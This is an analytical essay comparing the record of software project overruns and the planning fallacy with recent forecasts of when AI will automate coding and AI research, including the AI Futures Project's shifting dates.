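# What the software effort estimation record implies for forecasts of automated AI research

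## What is being estimated and what is being forecast

Software effort estimation means predicting how much work a programming task or project will take. Companies use estimates to bid for contracts, set budgets and plan staffing, and researchers have compared estimates with results since the 1980s. Forecasting advanced AI, a newer practice, means predicting when AI systems will be able to do some kind of work without human help. One such kind is AI research and engineering, which matters because systems that can do it could speed up the development of their successors.

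Effort means working time. Five programmers who spend two weeks on a project put in ten person-weeks of effort, though only two weeks pass on the calendar. An effort estimate is about the ten person-weeks, while an AI forecast is about calendar time. One does not convert neatly into the other. A company can sometimes finish sooner by adding people or computers, but sometimes it can't, because one step has to wait for another.

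### What "the estimate" can mean

An effort estimate is usually a single number, but the work could take many different lengths of time. The distribution of possible times is right-skewed, because no job takes less than zero time and some take many times longer than anyone expected. Suppose a programmer has repaired ten similar faults, and the repairs took 2, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 10 and 22 days. The most common time (the mode) is 2 days, the middle time (the median) is 4 days, and the average (the mean) is 6 days.

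A programmer asked how long the next repair will take could honestly answer two, four or six days. Two days is the most likely value, yet seven of the ten repairs took longer. Four days has roughly even odds of being enough. Six days is the right figure for a budget that covers many repairs, since these ten took sixty days in all. A manager who wants a promise that holds nine times in ten needs a figure of ten days. If the customer wants the fault fixed in three days, that is a target, not a prediction of how long the repair will take. Answering "two days" every time would have given the most likely value but planned for only a third of the effort the ten repairs took.

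Software engineers have often not made clear which of these numbers they mean. *Software effort estimation terminology* (Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold, 2005) reviewed eight popular textbooks and 23 research papers on estimation accuracy. One textbook and two papers used the term "effort estimate" clearly. In most of the others, it could have meant the most likely effort, the budget, the price or something else.

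The measured overrun depends on what estimators include in their estimates. At one Norwegian software company, Grimstad and colleagues asked for estimates of most likely effort, but some estimators added a buffer for risk. Projects overran the estimates without buffers by 11% on average, while projects with buffered estimates used 8% less effort than estimated. With the buffers removed, the second group's overrun was about 10%, so the estimators were about equally optimistic in both groups.

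Confusion between estimates and budgets also misled some members of the Norwegian parliament. A 2003 survey of software companies found that government projects overran the contractors' own most likely estimates by more than private projects did. A leading newspaper reported this as yearly overruns of six billion kroner in government IT, and some members of parliament took it as proof of wasted public money. But the survey had not looked at budgets, which normally include a buffer.

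### Overruns and the two ways of predicting

An overrun is the amount by which actual effort, cost or time exceeds the estimate, as a percentage of the estimate. A job estimated at 100 hours that takes 130 has overrun by 30%. *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation*, in IEEE Software, reports an average overrun of about 30% for software projects.

The formula is fair only if people built what they had estimated. One project in the Norwegian company had a 50% overrun that shrank to 10% once the researchers allowed for features the customer had added. Conversely, one of the three had worked on a project that met its deadline and budget because the team cut back on testing, and an outside survey would have counted its estimate as accurate.

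*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) introduced the term "planning fallacy" for the tendency to expect one's own project to go faster than similar past projects did. It notes that scientists and writers underestimate how long a project will take even when they have often missed their own schedules. Wishful thinking explains some of this, but the paper points out that the error often persists when people are penalized for underestimating.

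Their explanation was that planners normally look at the details of the case at hand, which later writers call the inside view. Someone planning a building may expect it to be ready on time because a late delivery, a strike and bad weather are each unlikely. But with ten independent troubles at 5% each, the chance of at least one is about 40%. The alternative, called the outside view, is to ignore how this particular plan might fail and ask how long such projects usually take.

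The outside view needs a reference class, meaning a set of past cases whose results can stand in for the new one. Choosing a class involves a trade-off between the amount of data and its similarity to the new case. To predict a novel's sales, a publisher could look at all hardcover novels, which are numerous but may have little in common with this one, or at the same author's earlier books, which are a closer match but few. Kahneman and Tversky also thought that some questions, such as the date of a cure for leukemia, were essentially unique and had little or no useful record to draw on.

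An automated AI researcher looks like one of those, since nobody has built one before. They did suggest a partial way around the difficulty, which was to compare projects by the percentage by which they exceeded their planned cost, rather than by the cost itself. This percentage is easier to compare across technologies because similar planning habits are at work in all of them. That is why a forecaster might look at software overruns, though it may not be a good enough reason.

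### The milestones and the measures

"AI that does AI research" is too vague to put a date on, so forecasters have written more exact definitions. The definitions relevant to this report come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and its collaborators.

The oldest of them is the superhuman coder. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defined it for *AI 2027*, a scenario of fast AI progress published in April 2025. To meet the definition, a company must be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget. The agents must also finish coding tasks, on average, 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. A company with 100 research engineers would thus be able to run 3,000 such agents. The definition covers writing the code for experiments but not deciding which experiments to run.

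The automated coder has a less demanding definition. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines it as AI coding tools that the leading AI company would keep over its human programmers if it had to give up one or the other. *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) gives a more exact test. If a present-day company removed every human coder and let the system use 5% of the computing power, the work would have to go as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. The test does not require thousands of agents running at 30 times human speed.

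A superhuman AI researcher must also have what the group calls research taste, which is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts the milestone roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The group's earlier definition of the same term also required the AI researchers to be 30 times faster and 30 times more numerous. The April 2025 and November 2026 forecasts for this milestone are therefore estimates for two different jobs, much as if a customer had changed the features halfway through a software project.

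Most of the forecasts discussed here use two measures, time horizon and uplift. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the system completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved. Uplift is the factor by which AI tools speed up a person's or a company's work, so 2x means twice as fast. Forecasters estimate how quickly uplift is growing and extend the trend to the level they would expect from an automated coder.

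The forecast dates are as lopsided as the ten repairs. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 10% chance that coding automation would arrive by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The span from 2027 to 2085 is an 80% prediction interval, meaning it should contain the outcome with 80% probability. With a spread like this, "the forecast" is as ambiguous as "the estimate". In April 2025 all the models that Lifland and Jurkovic presented had 2027 among the most likely years for a superhuman coder, and the scenario used that year. Lifland's own median was 2030, after allowing for factors outside the models, so readers who took 2027 as Lifland's even-odds date mistook a mode for a median.

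Forecasts come with conditions, too. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all thought a superhuman AI researcher would more likely than not arrive in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slowed development by much. This is a bit like a programmer's estimate that assumes a week without interruptions. If governments or companies do slow development substantially, the milestone can arrive late without the forecast having been wrong.

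### Where software estimation enters the forecasts

Software estimation enters these forecasts in four places. Underestimation makes the forecast date too early in some of them, but not all.

Building an automated researcher is itself a large software and research project. Lifland and Jurkovic listed skills that AI systems would still have to master after topping a benchmark of short research tasks, including handling large codebases, working without ready-made tests, and managing several projects that depend on one another. If forecasters allow too little time for this, the milestone will come later than they predicted. The record of software overruns is most directly relevant to this part of the forecast. However, the planning fallacy concerns people's estimates of their own projects, and an outside forecaster is estimating someone else's.

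**Human task times.** A time horizon measures how hard a task is in human working time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed to get a baseline time. For tasks without a reliable measurement, METR may use an expert's estimate, which is an effort estimate in the ordinary sense. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that this happens more often with long tasks, which matter most for the newest systems. If an expert estimates ten hours for a job that would take thirteen, an AI system that completes it gets credit for only ten. Underestimates therefore make AI look less capable than it is and, other things equal, make the forecast date too late.

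**Reported speedups.** If a programmer finishes a job in four hours with AI and estimates that it would have taken eight by hand, the reported uplift is 2x. But the eight hours is a guess. If the job would really have taken six hours, the uplift was 1.5x, and if ten, 2.5x. Such guesses now matter more to forecasting. Lifland and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that coding uplift was now their favorite basis for forecasts, partly because no one knows what time horizon an automated coder would need. I would not call that a mistake, but it replaces a mostly measured quantity, time horizon, with a mostly judged one. Judging the speedup of a whole company is harder still. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the company's progress at about twice its historical rate, but warns that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

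**Forecasts in parts.** Forecasters often use decomposition, which means splitting a question into pieces, estimating each one and combining the results. In one of their two methods, Lifland and Jurkovic started from the date when AI would top the benchmark and added the months needed to close seven remaining gaps. Lifland's median guesses ran from 1.4 months for handling parallel projects to 18 months for longer tasks, and included 5.5 months for work or obstacles that nobody had thought of. Later models are more elaborate, but the AI Futures Project says that only some of its parameters rest on data and that the others are intuitive guesses. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), one guessed parameter, which governs whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder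 from 2028 to 2049.

The sections below follow the order in which a careful forecaster would make the checks. The first check is the base rate, which is how far software projects overrun, given how loosely people use the word "estimate". The second is whether AI forecasts miss in the same direction, since several forecasters have recently had to move their dates earlier. The next sections cover optimism and incentives, the arithmetic of combining parts, the work that nobody listed, human task times and reported speedups. The width of the range and the size of any correction come last because they depend on everything before them.

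## Measuring how far software projects overrun

IEEE Software reports an average overrun of about 30%, which agrees with most of the older surveys. But most of those surveys had serious weaknesses, and an average is a poor summary of results this uneven.

### The surveys

*A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* (Moløkken and Jørgensen, 2003) covers ten surveys published between 1984 and 2002. It concludes that 60 to 80% of projects exceeded their estimated effort, their schedule or both, and that the average overrun in effort or cost was 30 to 40%.

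Only four of the ten surveys behind that average gave a size for the cost overrun. Three reported 33 or 34%, and the fourth, by the Standish Group, a consultancy, reported 89%. One of the low figures, from a 1984 study of 72 American projects, is a median. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) lists the mean for the same study as 67%, with the worst project more than 500% over. The "30 to 40%" therefore mixes two kinds of average, and it would be higher if all the surveys had used the mean.

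None of the ten surveys used a random sample. Response rates, where reported, ranged from 22.5% to 51.4%. Most of the surveys were questionnaires mailed to managers, who may be reluctant to report their own overruns. Every respondent worked in one of six Western countries.

A Norwegian survey from 2003 avoided some of these problems. *Effort and Schedule Estimation of Software Development Projects* (Moløkken-Østvold, 2004), a doctoral thesis by the first author of the 2003 review, describes the survey. The researchers grouped software companies by size, sampled at random within each group, and visited 18 of them. They interviewed senior managers and the managers of 52 projects. To keep companies from picking their best work, they asked for the most recently finished projects of at least 100 hours. They also asked what each of a project's estimates represented, and used the estimate of most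 likely effort made at the planning stage.

Of the 42 finished projects with usable records, 32 took more effort than estimated, 8 took less and 2 were on target. The mean overrun was 41% and the median 21%. The worst project took almost three times its estimate. Projects for public clients overran by 67% on average, against 21% for private clients.

The researchers divided each error by the smaller of the estimate and the actual effort, which makes underruns look bigger. With their formula, a job estimated at 188 hours that took 100 is an 88% underrun, while the ordinary formula, which divides by the estimate, gives 47%. The ordinary formula would therefore have given a mean somewhat above 41%.

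The interviews also gave a reason to distrust questionnaires. On average, senior managers thought their companies underestimated effort by 16%. They counted 45% of the past year's projects as successes, meaning on time, within the estimated effort and with all the required functions. Of the 44 projects that the researchers could analyze, two of which the companies had abandoned, only 5 met that standard.

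Larger projects may overrun more. In Norway the larger half of the projects overran by 52% on average and the smaller half by 30%, though with so few projects the gap could be chance. Most of the surveys that Moløkken and Jørgensen reviewed also found worse overruns on larger projects, but the 1984 American study found overruns equally common among small, medium and large projects.

### The CHAOS figure

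The 89% comes from the Standish Group's 1994 CHAOS report, which is much better known than any of the academic surveys. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, most papers and reports that mention a "software crisis" cite this study. An older paper, Putnam's *Software Costing and Life Cycle Control*, had already described cost overruns of 200 to 300% as almost universal for the previous 25 years.

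It is unclear which number Standish meant. Some of its texts gave an average overrun of 189%, while another said that projects cost 189% of their estimates, which is an overrun of 89%. Jørgensen and Moløkken argued in *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?* that there was good reason to doubt the figure. In an earlier draft of their critique, which Moløkken-Østvold included in the thesis, they recalculated the average from Standish's own table of overruns and got close to 89%. Of the 50 web pages they checked that cited the report, half gave the overrun as 189% and half used wording that meant 89%.

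Even 89% is more than twice what the academic surveys found. Part of the gap arises because Standish left out successful projects. It averaged only over "challenged" projects, which had missed on cost, time or functions, and possibly over cancelled ones too. But only 16% of the projects in the report were successful, so including them with an overrun of zero would only lower the 89% to around 70%. The questionnaire also seems to have had no box for a project that came in under budget, so a manager would have had to tick "less than 20% overrun".

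The sample was probably a bigger problem. According to a later Standish publication, the company asked IT executives in 1994 "to share failure stories". People who answer such a request will not describe a typical project. Nobody outside Standish can tell how much each problem contributed, because the company refused to explain its methods, calling the details business secrets.

In later CHAOS surveys, the average overrun fell to 142% in 1996, 69% in 1998, 45% in 2000 and 43% in 2002. The software news site InfoQ reported that the first drop worried Standish's founder, Jim Johnson, enough that he held back the 1996 survey while the company looked for a cause. Johnson attributed the drop to changes in software development itself. The critics' suggestion that later samples contained fewer failure stories is easier to believe than the idea that the industry halved its overruns between 1996 and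 1998.

In *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures*, Eveleens and Verhoef (2010) tested Standish's definitions on data they knew well, 5,457 forecasts for 1,211 real projects. The resulting figures did not match what had happened in those projects. Eveleens and Verhoef also argued that managing by the definitions makes estimates worse. For example, a company that padded every estimate would rarely count as over budget.

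Their last objection applies to more than CHAOS, because an average over companies that mean different things by "estimate" is hard to interpret. The Norwegian researchers asked companies what they meant by the word, but few others did.

Bad base rates can excuse past overruns and distort new forecasts. The draft critique mentions a project that cost about two and a half times its estimate, which a report excused because the industry average was supposedly 189%. A forecaster who adds 89% or 189% to an AI timeline because of the CHAOS report is relying on a number that its publisher has never properly defined.

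### The heavy tail

The academic surveys may also have missed some very large overruns. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, compared budgets with results for 1,471 IT projects. Most were large, with an average cost of $167 million, and 92% belonged to public agencies. The average cost overrun was an unremarkable 27%, but one project in six was what they called a black swan, and these overran their budgets by 200% on average.

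The sixth of projects that overran by 200% added 33 percentage points to the average overrun, more than the whole 27%. The other five-sixths must therefore have come in about 8% under budget on average. It is possible that almost none of the projects had an overrun near 27%.

The 2022 paper by Flyvbjerg and colleagues has a larger sample, with estimated and actual costs for 4,677 projects completed between 2002 and 2014. The researchers asked 367 firms for records, and 29 agreed, some of them consultancies with data on many clients. They got the rest from American federal agencies through freedom of information requests. On average, projects cost 1.8 times their estimates. The median ratio was 1.0, and overruns and underruns were about equally common.

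A mean that far above the median is the mark of a heavy tail, in which extreme cases are rare but much more frequent than a bell curve would allow. Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted a power law to projects that cost more than twice their estimates. There were 495 of these, or about 11% of the sample. (The paper gives 26.5%, which cannot be a share of all 4,677.) If *x* is actual cost divided by estimated cost, the probability density in the tail falls in proportion to *x* to the power −2.3. The chance that a project in the tail costs more than *x* times its estimate is then

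(*x* / 2)^−1.3.

Once a project has cost twice its estimate, there is a 41% chance that it will cost more than four times the estimate, a 12% chance that it will cost more than ten times and a 5% chance that it will cost more than twenty times. The median project in this tail costs 3.4 times its estimate, but the mean is 8.7 times. The tail contains only 11% of projects but accounts for half of the overall mean of 1.8, since 11% of 8.7 is about 0.9.

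The worst overrun in the data was on a small job to customize workflow software, which was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000. That one project, out of 4,677, raised the mean overrun by about six percentage points.

Small samples therefore usually understate the average overrun. On the fitted curve, a little over 1% of projects cost more than ten times their estimates. A survey of 42 projects is more likely than not to include none of these, and its average will then be too low. The average also stabilizes slowly as the sample grows, because under this power law a sample ten times as large should contain a worst case about six times as bad.

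Flyvbjerg and colleagues go further and write that the average overrun for IT projects does not exist, because the far end of the tail looks even fatter than the main fit and would make the theoretical mean infinite. But that part of the curve depends on about a hundred projects, and real organizations stop paying at some point, so actual overruns are limited. A safer conclusion is that nobody should trust an average overrun to within ten or twenty percentage points.

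One suggested explanation for extreme overruns is that trouble in one component spreads to others that depend on it. A computer simulation of 300 linked components produced a similar tail of extreme overruns, but the study did not test the explanation on real projects.

The median overrun was 21% in Norway, where three-quarters of projects overran, but zero in the 2022 data. The most likely reason for the difference is that the two groups of researchers used different estimates. The Norwegian figures compare hours worked with the project team's most likely estimate. The 2022 figures compare money spent with the cost in the final business case, which organizations had negotiated and which could include up to 15% for contingencies. Another possible reason is that firms that keep good records and agree to share them run their projects better than most. The Norwegian median is probably the closer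 match for a forecaster's own best guess with no buffer.

### Money, effort and calendar time

For AI forecasts, schedule overruns matter more than cost overruns. They are usually smaller, as the table shows.

| Projects | Effort or cost overrun | Schedule overrun |
|---|---|---|
| 72 American projects, 1984 (mean) | 36% (effort) | 22% |
| 42 Norwegian projects, 2003 (mean) | 41% (effort) | 25% |
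| 42 Norwegian projects, 2003 (median) | 21% (effort) | 9% |
| Black swans among 1,471 IT projects, 2011 (mean) | 200% (cost) | almost 70% |

A team that falls behind can add people or work longer hours, which takes more effort and money but saves some time. Projects can also finish late without going over budget. *Overspend?* (2013), an analysis of public-sector IT projects, reports that the typical project was on budget but took 24% longer than planned. Even among the 18% of projects with extreme cost overruns, which typically cost 130% more than planned, the usual delay was 41%.

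The tail is thinner for schedules, too. In Flyvbjerg and colleagues' schedule data for 962 projects, the exponent was 3.3 instead of 2.3. On that curve, about a quarter of the projects that finished more than 8% late took over twice the planned time, and fewer than 1% took over ten times. But their literature review includes a study of 106 projects at one company, which on average took twice as long as estimated.

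All of these figures leave out projects that never finished. Two of the 44 in Norway had been abandoned, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues had no data on cancelled projects because organizations rarely track what those cost. They point out that including cancelled projects would make the record worse. In a forecast of AI milestones, the counterpart of a cancelled project is a line of research that fails, so that someone has to start again with another approach. A base rate drawn only from finished projects doesn't account for such failures.

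Changes of scope cause a different problem. *Appendix A How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?*, published by Cambridge University Press, notes that a project with a large overrun is almost never exactly the one originally costed, because the design has changed along the way. It still counts spending above the approved budget as an overrun, which makes sense for whoever pays the bill but not for judging the estimator.

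### Experience and formulas

There is little sign that estimates have improved since the 1980s, even though programmers got better tools and companies built up records of past projects. The Norwegian results from 2003 look much like those from the 1980s. Jørgensen's *Forecasting of Software Development Work Effort* (2007) reports no substantial improvement, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no significant trend in cost overruns between 2002 and 2014. A British survey did report an average cost overrun of only 18% in 2003, but its respondents had selected themselves. None of this evidence covers the years in which programmers have worked with AI, and it would be rash to assume that the old overrun rate still holds.

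Researchers put most of their work into formal models. In a typical one, effort equals a constant times the size of the program raised to some power, adjusted for factors such as complexity and the team's skill. Jørgensen refers to 184 journal papers that introduced or evaluated such models. Companies mostly ignored the models. In Norway, the managers of 84% of projects relied entirely on expert judgment, and those who combined judgment with a model did no better.

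Jørgensen found sixteen studies that directly compared estimates by experts with estimates from models. The experts were more accurate on average in ten studies and the models in six. In the six field studies, which followed real work, experts and models were each more accurate in three. Twelve studies reported the average percentage error, ignoring its direction. Weighted by the number of estimates in each study, this error was 99% for experts and 107% for models. Without one laboratory study that had especially bad estimates, it was 78% for both.

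This is unusual, because in medicine and many other fields simple statistical formulas normally match or beat expert judgment. Jørgensen suggests two reasons why software might be different. The relation between a program's size and the work it takes is not stable, because technology and methods keep changing, and experts often know things that the formula leaves out, such as that one of the programmers has just solved a very similar problem. The studies can't settle the matter, since few of them describe how the experts reached their estimates, and an estimate can influence the work that follows it.

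Models did somewhat better when researchers had fitted them to data from the same organization. Models of AI timelines lack this advantage because they have no finished cases to draw on. A formula can make a forecaster's assumptions easier to check but, judging by the software record, it does not make the forecast more accurate.

Combining methods looks more promising, though only four of the studies tried it. The combined estimates were about as accurate as the best single method, which is useful when nobody knows in advance which method will be best.

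An estimator's own record also helps predict their future accuracy. In a study of twenty experienced programmers that Jørgensen cites, the correlation between accuracy on earlier and later tasks was 0.40. Using past errors to predict which of two programmers would be more overoptimistic next time would have given the right answer 68% of the time. This is a reason to check how an AI forecaster's earlier predictions turned out before giving much weight to the next one.

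### Research and development projects

Most of the projects discussed so far were fairly routine. They produced things that someone had built before in some form, such as ordering systems and personnel databases. Nobody has automated AI research before, so the record of projects that depended on new technology is also relevant, even though it is older and smaller.

Marshall and Meckling (1962), in *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development*, studied 22 aircraft and missiles for the RAND Corporation, which advised the US Air Force. For each one, they divided the latest available estimate of the production cost per unit by the earliest. The average ratio was 6.5, and the highest was 57.6, for a missile. The median, calculated from their table, was only 1.8, so a few cases again pulled the average up.

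Some of the increase was not the estimators' fault, because prices had risen and the Air Force usually bought fewer units than planned, which made each one more expensive. After correcting for both, Marshall and Meckling got an average of 3.2 by one method and 2.4 by another.

Estimates were much worse for equipment that needed bigger technical advances. For cargo and tanker aircraft, which resembled planes already in commercial use, the adjusted average was 1.2. For missiles it was 6.4 or 4.1, depending on the method. Accuracy also improved as development went on. Marshall and Meckling thought that estimators were usually fairly good at costing the design they were given, and that the estimates went wrong because the design later changed. Sometimes it changed because a part turned out much heavier than planned, and sometimes because the customer wanted something new.

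They also found that no single multiplier would fix the estimates. Multiplying every early figure by a factor that removed the average bias still left a good deal of error, because some estimates had been nearly right and others far off. Two of the six missiles had unadjusted ratios of 1.5 or less.

An automated AI researcher seems closer to the missiles than to the cargo planes, but there are several reasons not to multiply an AI forecast by four or six. The ratios cover production costs but not development costs, and they don't directly measure delays. Some of the "latest" figures were still estimates. Military contractors of the time could usually recover whatever they spent, so a low early figure helped them win the contract and cost them little later. Marshall and Meckling doubted that their results would apply equally to privately financed projects. They also left out basic research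 and the first testing of new ideas to keep the study manageable, not because this work was more predictable. Some of the work needed to automate AI research probably belongs in that category, and their ratios may be too low for it.

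## Deciding whether AI forecasts err in the same direction

Most of the recent AI forecasts that anyone has scored predicted too long a wait, whereas software estimates tend to be too short. Adding about 30% to the predicted wait, which would correct for the typical software overrun, would have made those AI forecasts worse.

The main exceptions came from the heads of AI companies, who were talking about their own projects. Forecasts about replacing people also have a worse record than forecasts about test scores, and a forecast of an automated coder is a forecast about replacing people.

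### How recent forecasts turned out

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts by several groups with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public both expected much slower progress than occurred. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. So did Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people, had a significant chance of arriving by 2030.

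Several of these forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives expert forecasts for FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems that usually take specialists hours or days. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's forecasts for time horizons. The table compares some of the forecasts with the results.

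| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Experts: 55% by 2027, 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming problems) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Experts: 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by early May 2026 |
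| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The experts' time-horizon forecast went wrong by implying slower progress than the recent trend. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the best measured AI system had an 80% time horizon of 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast for December was 3.4 hours, which implied a doubling about every seven months. That was close to the average rate from 2019 to 2025, but progress had been faster since 2024. A doubling every four months would have given about six hours, which was Todd's prediction. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model.

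Todd gives a similar explanation for the earlier misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. Todd also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. On a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% takes as long as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a low score can become a high one quickly.

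The misses are not independent, because so many forecasters made the same mistake about the same trend. Better models raised test scores, time horizons and revenue together. The software surveys covered dozens or thousands of separate projects, but the finding that most AI forecasts were too slow may be closer to one large surprise counted many times.

Cotra had a similar experience. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The longest at the time was about five hours. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) that the January forecasts already felt "much too conservative", and guessed that the longest horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

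Cotra came to think the 24-hour forecast was too low before it had been scored. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so that estimate alone could not show that the forecast was too low. Cotra relied partly on other evidence, such as AI agents that had written a browser or a compiler, work that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra also doubted that METR could produce enough long tasks to measure time horizons through the end of the year.

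The largest miss was in mathematics. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a 2024 survey of people who had published at leading AI venues. According to Todd, their median estimate was that AI would first solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. On September 8, 2026, less than two years into an expected wait of about 29, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. The work reportedly took as many as 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars' worth of computing (Klainerman 2026, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*). In November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's Claude models, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026)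 counts dozens of other open problems that AI systems, or people with heavy AI help, solved within a few months.

Forecasters who followed AI more closely did only somewhat better. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81% and another quarter at only about 30%. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly from expecting a bigger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the result, in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

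At least one group of forecasters erred in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also nearly right about RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. They were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software faults, expecting 88% when the best score was 80.9%. Their forecasts were too low for computer use and much too low for a cybersecurity test.

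These forecasters were unusual, since half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They may also have benefited from good timing. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* points out that OpenAI's o3 model scored 24% on FrontierMath in December 2024, already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among those who had answered before it came out. People who answered later raised their forecasts. Yet even this group expected the leading companies to have $16 billion in annualized revenue at the end of 2025, but actual revenue was $30.4 billion.

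Todd found that company leaders were the only group that mostly predicted progress too early. As a rule of thumb, he writes, what they expected in six months took six to 18. Todd calls this only a little too optimistic, but in a software project it would mean an overrun of up to 200%. One of these forecasts, Anthropic's prediction of AI as capable as a Nobel Prize winner in most fields by early 2027, is almost due. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argued that it was unlikely to come true.

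The planning fallacy would explain why the people building the systems expected them too soon, but not why most outsiders expected them too late. The outsiders' error seems to have more to do with a trend that sped up.

### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

Over the long run, members of the AI Futures Project have mostly moved their AGI forecasts earlier. By AGI they mean an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast as 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021, 2038 in January 2024 and 2032 by December 2024.

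The *AI 2027* forecasters moved their dates later after publishing it in April 2025, then earlier again. The table gives their medians. The milestone changes partway down the table, so not all rows are comparable with each other.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
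| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In the nine months to January 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast date for AGI moved about two and a half years later and Lifland's about three and a half. In those months alone, the forecasts resembled a late software project, where the expected finish moves away faster than time passes. Lifland's reasons in July 2025 for moving to a later date included mistakes in the group's model and a METR experiment in which AI tools had slowed programmers down.

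Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave reasons for the change in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. The newest models had continued the faster trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time of time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon required for an automated coder, from three years of work to one, because he was impressed by Opus 4.6.

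The AI Futures Project has also compared events with the *AI 2027* scenario. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to roughly 70 to 90%.

At 90% of the scenario's pace, something that took ten months in the scenario takes 11.1 months in reality, and at 70% it takes 14.3, so durations overran by 11 to 43%. The usual 30% software overrun is inside that range and corresponds to a pace of 77%. The comparison is reasonably fair because the scenario used dates close to the most likely ones, and the Norwegian researchers also measured overruns against the most likely effort.

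The delay was small in absolute terms. One version of the group's model that matched the scenario predicted a superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 70 to 90% of that pace, it would take 26 to 33 months, so the coder would arrive between late May and the end of December 2027.

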